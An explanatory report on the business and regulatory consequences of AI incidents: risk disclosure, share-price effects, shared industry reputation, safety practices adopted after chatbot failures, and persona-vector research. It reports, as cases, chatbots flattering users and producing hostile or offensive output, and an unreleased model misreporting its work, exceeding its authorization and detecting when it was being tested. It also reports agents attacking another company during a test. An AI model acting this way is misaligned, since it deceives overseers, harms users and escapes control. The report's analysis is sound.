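In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet's filings had already warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that kind before or afterwards.

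Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security breaches. They did so for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. The undisclosed share of system failures fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026. For harms to society, the undisclosed share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

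Harms to society may go undisclosed because they rarely cost the company anything. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. The figures were 60% and none for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta. Size can't explain these differences within one company, but it may explain some missing disclosures, since even a costly incident may be too small to matter to a company as large as Alphabet. Amazon, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, although failures such as injured workers harm the company too. Allmendinger and colleagues did not measure the costs, so the link to money is only a plausible inference.

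In its filings, Tesla warns investors about people relying too much on its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely don't disclose similar risks from their chatbots. Companies that only use an AI system had disclosed the type of risk involved before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supply one.

Counting half of the incidents as disclosed is generous, because a vague sentence about a company's AI can count as a match. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla made one of these revisions, naming its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash. Companies reported 33 of the incidents themselves.

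A second study, using a different method, found similar results. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched company filings from the year after each of 307 incidents. Companies specifically described 4 incidents and mentioned only a legal consequence of 3 more. Those seven tended to involve lawsuits, regulators or large losses, such as about $304 million at the property website Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so they share its bias towards incidents that reached the news.

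Companies rarely respond in other public ways either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in the same database and found only 48 tagged with a response from a developer, a deployer or someone else. The database may have missed some responses.

The evidence from filings and share prices leaves out the companies behind ChatGPT and Grok. Allmendinger and colleagues' sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and X because they did not file with the SEC as listed companies do, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Event studies also leave out private companies, which have no daily share price.

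### Does a warning soften the fall?

In a 2026 article in the management magazine *EFMD Global Focus*, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, Tianqi Jiang, Jordan Neyland, Zhao Wang and Fan Zhang found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

The simplest explanation is that investors had already allowed for the risk. If they think a company has a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost it $1 billion, they will value it $100 million lower in advance. If the scandal then happens, the company's value will fall by the other $900 million, whereas it would have fallen by the full $1 billion if investors had never considered the risk. Shareholders lose $1 billion either way, so the smaller fall doesn't mean a smaller penalty.

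Other possible explanations are that companies that disclose more are larger, or that the risks they disclose are less serious. If warnings do reduce the fall, companies have a reason to write many of them, but investors learn little from a warning copied into every annual report. Companies' warnings about cyberattacks, for example, had been associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed.

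More specific disclosure can make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. Investors can use injury records to compare mines, but they can't compare companies using a general sentence about AI errors.

### When five companies share one reputation

Event studies measure what a failure costs the company that caused it, but some of the loss may fall on its competitors. In the spillover experiments, one AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, argues that companies have less incentive to be careful when competitors share the loss. Its example is a hypothetical "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, that would damage every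 developer's reputation.

Suppose five equal companies share one reputation. A scandal at any of them costs the industry $100 million in lost business, or $20 million per company. Each company has a 20% chance of causing a scandal each year and can cut that to 10% by spending $5 million on a precaution. The precaution reduces the industry's expected loss by 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, so it is worth buying for the industry as a whole. But the company that pays for it saves only 10% of $20 million, or $2 million.

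| One company's expected cost per year | The other four skip the precaution | The other four buy it |
|---|---|---|
| It skips the precaution | $20 million | $12 million |
| It buys the precaution | $23 million | $15 million |

Each company saves $3 million by skipping the precaution, whatever the others do. But if all five skip it, each has an expected cost of $20 million a year, compared with $15 million if all five buy it.

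One reply is that customers can tell brands apart. If the company that fails loses $60 million and each competitor loses $10 million, the precaution saves the failing company $6 million and is worth buying. Competitors may even gain from a scandal, as Microsoft seemed to when its shares rose on the day Alphabet's fell over Bard. If a company stands to lose $120 million, and $20 million of that would go to its rivals, it has a reason to spend up to $12 million on a precaution that saves the industry as a whole only $10 million.

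The five-bank study allows only a rough and shaky comparison of the two kinds of loss. Alongside the 21% average loss, Durongkadej and colleagues found a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. Because the industry is much larger than one bank, even that small percentage can be a large sum. If a $50 billion bank lost 21% and the rest of a $5 trillion industry lost 0.13%, the bank would lose $10.5 billion and the others $6.5 billion, or nearly 40% of the total.

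Competitors probably share more of the loss from some failures than from others. A customer annoyed by one chatbot's errors can try another, but an accident serious enough to make governments restrict the technology would hurt every developer. The argument that competitors share the loss is therefore most convincing for rare, severe accidents and least convincing for embarrassing answers.

A company's size can also restore some of its incentive to take precautions. Suppose that one company has 60% of the business, four others have 10% each, and a scandal at any of them hurts each in proportion to its share. The large company buys the precaution because doing so saves it $6 million. The small ones don't, because each would save only $1 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The expected number of scandals per year then falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, compared with 0.5 if all five bought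 it. A large developer can therefore take precautions and still suffer from a start-up's mistakes.

Industries can also police themselves. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. In the example with five equal companies, an agreement that made everyone buy the precaution would save each company $5 million a year. But a member that secretly skipped it would save another $3 million, so the agreement needs inspections and a penalty larger than that extra saving.

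An insurer could do the inspecting. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a single specialised insurer for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers, preferably one they own together. This insurer would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would gain from making all of them careful. According to the article, governments would probably have to require this arrangement, and ordinary insurers are currently excluding AI from their coverage. Insurance would also mainly cover damages, so each company would still bear its own share of the lost business.

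A shared reputation can encourage companies to give safety research away. Suppose the $5 million in the example pays for a discovery that the other four companies can copy for free. If the discovery halves every company's chance of a scandal, the company that funded it reduces its own expected loss from $20 million to $10 million. It gains $5 million after paying for the research, though it would gain more if a competitor paid. If customers judged each brand separately, the company would have a reason to keep the discovery secret.

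### Harms that markets do not price

Markets discipline a company best when it harms its own customers, because they can leave. Markets do much less to protect other people. For example, the women in the photographs that Grok altered did not have to be customers of xAI, and many had no purchases to withhold. A lawsuit can make up for this only if the victims discover the harm, know who caused it and have enough at stake to sue.

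Delay reduces a company's incentive to prevent harm, even when it eventually pays. Let D be the damages, t the number of years before payment, r the yearly rate at which the company discounts future money, and q the chance that anyone proves its responsibility. The expected bill is worth q × D / (1 + r)ᵗ today. With damages of $100 million in ten years, a discount rate of 10% and a one-in-five chance of proof, that comes to about $7.7 million. A company that cares only about money would spend no more than that to prevent the harm. Its managers may spend less if they expect to leave before the payment is due, or if the company might not survive until then.

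Evidence of a harm can also take years to accumulate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective rules if they act early but leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Investors have a similar problem. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, has no announcement date for investors to react to, so researchers have no day to examine in an event study.

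Other harms are spread too thinly for individuals to act. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $20. A class action can combine such claims when the victims have similar losses and a common defendant. Class actions do little about disinformation, because it can damage public debate without giving any individual a claim for money.

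Some harms are hard to trace to a particular system. A scam victim can seldom tell whether a model wrote the message, let alone which one. Allmendinger and colleagues count 3,828 incidents of malicious use. In 1,706 of them (45%), they could not identify from the records a supplier or user of the AI system to hold responsible. A developer whose model was used in one of those 1,706 incidents will probably never lose money or customers over it.

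Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to turn such harms into financial risks, for example through fines. A fine can raise D, and an investigation can raise q, but only if the regulator learns of the harm. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public, so customers and investors may never hear of them.

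## Which safety practices followed, compared across the cases

A fine or a fall in the share price protects users only if the company then changes how it works. Microsoft, Google, Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI all changed something after their chatbots failed. Air Canada noted its chatbot's mistake, but nothing shows what it did next. In this table, the time to the first fix runs from the release of the faulty product or feature to the company's first change in response to the failure.

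| Case | Kind of failure | Who was harmed | Time to first fix | Main source of pressure | Cost to the company | Practice that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Bing's "Sydney" | Hostile, erratic replies | Users it insulted or threatened | 10 days | Press | Too small to see in the share price | Tests with simulated conversations |
| Google: Bard, Gemini's images, AI Overviews | False statements and pictures | People it misled or offended | Images: about 21 days; Overviews: within about 14 | Public ridicule, investors | About $100 billion (Bard) and $97 billion (images) in market value, regained within months | Limits on sources and on when Overviews appear |
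| Air Canada | False statement | One customer | Unknown | Small-claims tribunal | C$812 | None known |
| Character.AI | Harmful advice and attachment (alleged) | Children, according to their families | About two years | Lawsuits, regulators | Undisclosed settlements, lost investors | No open-ended chats for under-18s |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Flattery; harmful advice (alleged) | Vulnerable users, according to lawsuits | Flattering update: 3 days | Users, then lawsuits | Lawsuits still pending | Tests for sycophancy and distress |
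| xAI: Grok | Offensive and illegal content | Jews; women and children in altered photographs | Hitler posts: 1 day; images: 16 days | Governments | Two short national blocks, no fine yet | Published system prompts; a partial block on undressing people |

Companies usually responded first by limiting the product without changing the model. Microsoft shortened conversations, Google switched off a feature, OpenAI edited the system prompt, and xAI paused Grok's replies. A company can make any of these changes within hours, whereas retraining a model takes much longer.

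Most of the companies also had some warning beforehand. A forum user complained about Sydney, Google's staff complained about Bard, and OpenAI's testers thought the flattering update felt off. xAI had a scandal over Grok's system prompt two months before Grok's posts about Hitler.

The cases differ most in how long the fault went uncorrected. Companies made their first fix within about three weeks when the fault was publicly visible. Character.AI's users talked to its chatbots in private, and the company announced its main safety measures only after Megan Garcia sued. OpenAI acted within three days on its chatbot's flattery, which users were mocking in public, but it did not acknowledge that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations until after Adam Raine's parents sued.

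Courts and governments seem to have brought about the more expensive changes. Character.AI barred teenagers from their main activity on its service after lawsuits and an official inquiry, and xAI restricted a popular image feature after two countries blocked Grok. Pressure from users and the press mostly led to cheaper changes, such as better tests. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and Air Canada is an exception because it lost before a tribunal but made no known lasting change. Character.AI's restriction may not outlast the company's sale.

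### Practices that spread

Multiple developers now use several of the same safety practices. The evidence that a chatbot failure prompted these practices is good for some and poor for others.

The evidence is best for public accounts of what went wrong. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI each published one within days or weeks of a failure. OpenAI has since begun to treat such accounts as routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, makes incident investigation one of three parts of the safety documentation the company wants before it continues training its most advanced models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. By then, however, the incidents that most worried the company involved AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

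Age checks are also clearly linked to failures. Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions when it introduced its new checks. OpenAI announced stronger protections for teenagers a week after the Raines sued, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters five months after its rules leaked. OpenAI has also endorsed SB 1119, a California bill on protections for young people. These measures still depend on identifying children who registered as adults.

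OpenAI attributes its sycophancy test to the flattering update of April 2025. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. But the failure only led OpenAI to adopt a method that its competitor Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, already had. It is unclear how many other developers test for distress before a release.

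Chatbot failures prompted only some of the published rules for model behaviour. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts because of the "white genocide" answers, but Anthropic had already published a "constitution" for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI its Model Spec in 2024. Laws also push companies to publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework explaining how its safety practices fit new requirements in California and the EU, though it covers the company's conduct more than the chatbot's behaviour.

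Staged release, in which a company gives a few users access before the rest, was the practice least influenced by these scandals. Microsoft had already used a waiting list for the new Bing, and it did not prevent the Sydney scandal. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to businesses first so that they could repair security weaknesses. Anthropic had restricted its model Mythos in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That ability gave OpenAI a reason for caution that did not depend on the earlier chatbot scandals.

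### Research on why models change character

Sydney and Grok both raised the question of why a model trained as a helpful assistant sometimes writes as somebody else. Anthropic has studied this question. Its *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of a paper, opens with Sydney declaring its love for users and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", then mentions flattery and invented facts as subtler changes of the same kind.

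A second project, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), mentions neither chatbot in its abstract or introduction, and Anthropic's summary of it refers only to models "adopting evil alter egos". Even the first project's mention of the scandals is modest evidence that they motivated the work, because researchers often use a famous example to introduce work they would have done anyway.

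Both projects look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To find a persona vector for flattery, say, the researchers collect answers that flatter and answers that don't, and subtract:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The more strongly the activations for a new conversation point in the direction v, the more likely the model is to flatter. This signal appears before the model writes its answer, so a developer could use it as an alarm. Adding v to the activations made the models flatter people, which is good evidence that v influences their behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

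Subtracting the vector from a finished model reduced the unwanted trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. Fitting bad training data then required less change to the model's own character, and the model kept nearly all its ability.

Persona vectors can also identify training data that would give a model unwanted traits. They flagged some examples that neither people nor a language model judge had found suspicious. For instance, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector. This matters for companion chatbots, whose developers may train on many such conversations.

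Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations across 1,200 answers per role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a line with fantastical characters at one end and professional ones at the other. Each model's normal manner lay almost at the professional end. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average role to that normal manner.

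They then simulated thousands of conversations. The models stayed close to their normal character when helping with coding, but moved steadily away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The experiments fit both kinds of case, since Kevin Roose had asked Sydney about its hidden self and the teenagers in the lawsuits had confided in their chatbots. But the experiments don't prove that the same thing happened in those products, because the models were different and the users were simulated.

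The researchers' remedy, activation capping, intervenes only when a model's position on the axis leaves its normal range. Suppose that range is 8 to 12 (invented numbers) and a conversation pulls the position down to 5. Capping moves it back up to 8 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Anthropic reports that capping roughly halved harmful answers to prompts meant to give the model a dangerous persona, without reducing its abilities. In simulated conversations, it also stopped one model from encouraging a user's delusions and another from supporting thoughts of self-harm.

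Half of the harmful answers remained, and Anthropic calls the work an early step. xAI attributes Grok's posts in July 2025 to its own instructions, which had told Grok to match the tone of the posts around it. If that is right, Anthropic's work would probably have done little about them, and removing the instructions was a simpler fix.

### Do companies now hold models back?

OpenAI withheld at least one model and one product in 2026. In March it halted the erotic version of ChatGPT that chief executive Sam Altman had promised adults. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the company wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. The article also calls the project one of several "side quests" the company had shelved, so OpenAI may also have wanted to focus on its main business.

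On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that tests had found more deception than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did not accurately report what it had done.

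After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when other results looked good. It kept that promise in September 2026. This is some evidence that OpenAI still applied what it learned in 2025, though Jain complained about a model exceeding its instructions, which OpenAI had more recent reasons to worry about.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named that attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as two developments that showed growing risks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being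 responsible*, lists resignations and former researchers' public warnings among the pressures that followed for OpenAI, which Florida was already suing.

Waiting may also have cost OpenAI less than usual. In the earlier formula, C includes business lost by launching late, but OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui reports that demand for it was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers gains less from attracting more. Altman was also discussing a voluntary pause with rival developers, which would have reduced OpenAI's risk of falling behind.

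Investors pushed OpenAI both toward and away from caution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman postponed selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion privately. The day after OpenAI shelved the model, the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. Both accounts can be true, because a company can ignore warnings in spring and heed its tests in September, after an attack has shown the consequences of ignoring them.

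One shelved model doesn't show how strict OpenAI's standard is, because outsiders can't see which models barely passed. Google had kept LaMDA from the public to protect its reputation, but gave up that caution when ChatGPT appeared. A rival's success could put similar pressure on OpenAI to give up its new caution.

### The audits in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation the US government's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Most of the chatbot scandals were at least a year old by then.

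The accord itself contained no dates. The companies, with xAI now represented by its owner SpaceX, agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own staff, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
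| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls and, if possible, have independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still release its next model before the auditor has examined anything. The company also chooses its auditor, who may hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing a client. Common standards for auditors would help with this problem, and OpenAI supports a California bill, AB 1405, that would set some.

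Some signatories presented the accord as a way to win public trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies needed to build confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." If they mean it, their companies see a commercial benefit in being checked. But people will learn little from an audit unless someone publishes the findings, and the published deadlines don't require that.

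### Do embarrassing faults crowd out hidden ones?

Critics of learning from scandals object that companies fix whatever embarrassed them. A rude chatbot makes headlines, so staff work on its tone, while a fault users never notice gets less attention even if it does more harm. Mowshowitz made a similar point in 2023 about racist remarks.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o supports the objection. The company withdrew the version that users ridiculed but left a milder form of the same fault in use, and it didn't search conversations for signs of distress until later that year.

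Google's AI Overviews are a less dramatic example. In Oumi's tests, the answers became more accurate but harder to confirm from the linked pages. Readers who get a correct answer rarely check the link, so few would complain about this. There is no evidence that work on the more visible errors made the answers harder to confirm.

Grok fits the objection less well. Its sexualised images were as public as its praise for Hitler and far more harmful, yet xAI took much longer to restrict them, probably because the image feature was so popular and commercially valuable.

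The reply to the objection is that developers use the same methods against both kinds of fault. Microsoft simulated conversations in response to Sydney's threats, but the method works for any harmful reply that staff can describe. Anthropic's researchers used one automated procedure, which needs only a description of a trait, to find vectors for malice, flattery and invented facts. Activation capping helped both with prompts meant to make the model act as a villain and with conversations in which a distressed user had not tried to provoke it. On this view, Sydney was useful because it made people study a weakness that also harms users in private.

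GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence for the reply. OpenAI held the model back before the public had used it for misreporting its own work, a kind of fault that many users would never have noticed.

However, having a method doesn't mean a company will use it on the right problem. OpenAI released its flattering update without a sycophancy test, although Anthropic's was more than two years old. Companies also can't test for a fault until someone has described it. GPT-5 improved greatly on OpenAI's tests of distressing conversations, but the Stanford psychiatrists found that it missed harmful patterns that built up over many messages. Capping may also miss some faults, because it corrects a model that has stopped acting like an assistant, and a model can flatter people or give wrong medical advice while still acting like one.

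Good test results are also weaker evidence about hidden faults than about visible ones, because users will report a visible fault that the tests missed. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended its published report on the model's tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI told readers to weigh the good results against the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

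The reply is therefore right about the tools, but companies have usually chosen where to use them in the way the objection describes. Outside auditors could change that by asking for tests that no scandal has yet suggested. The White House's instructions instead direct them to a serious danger that had already been in the headlines since the summer. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal controls are to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
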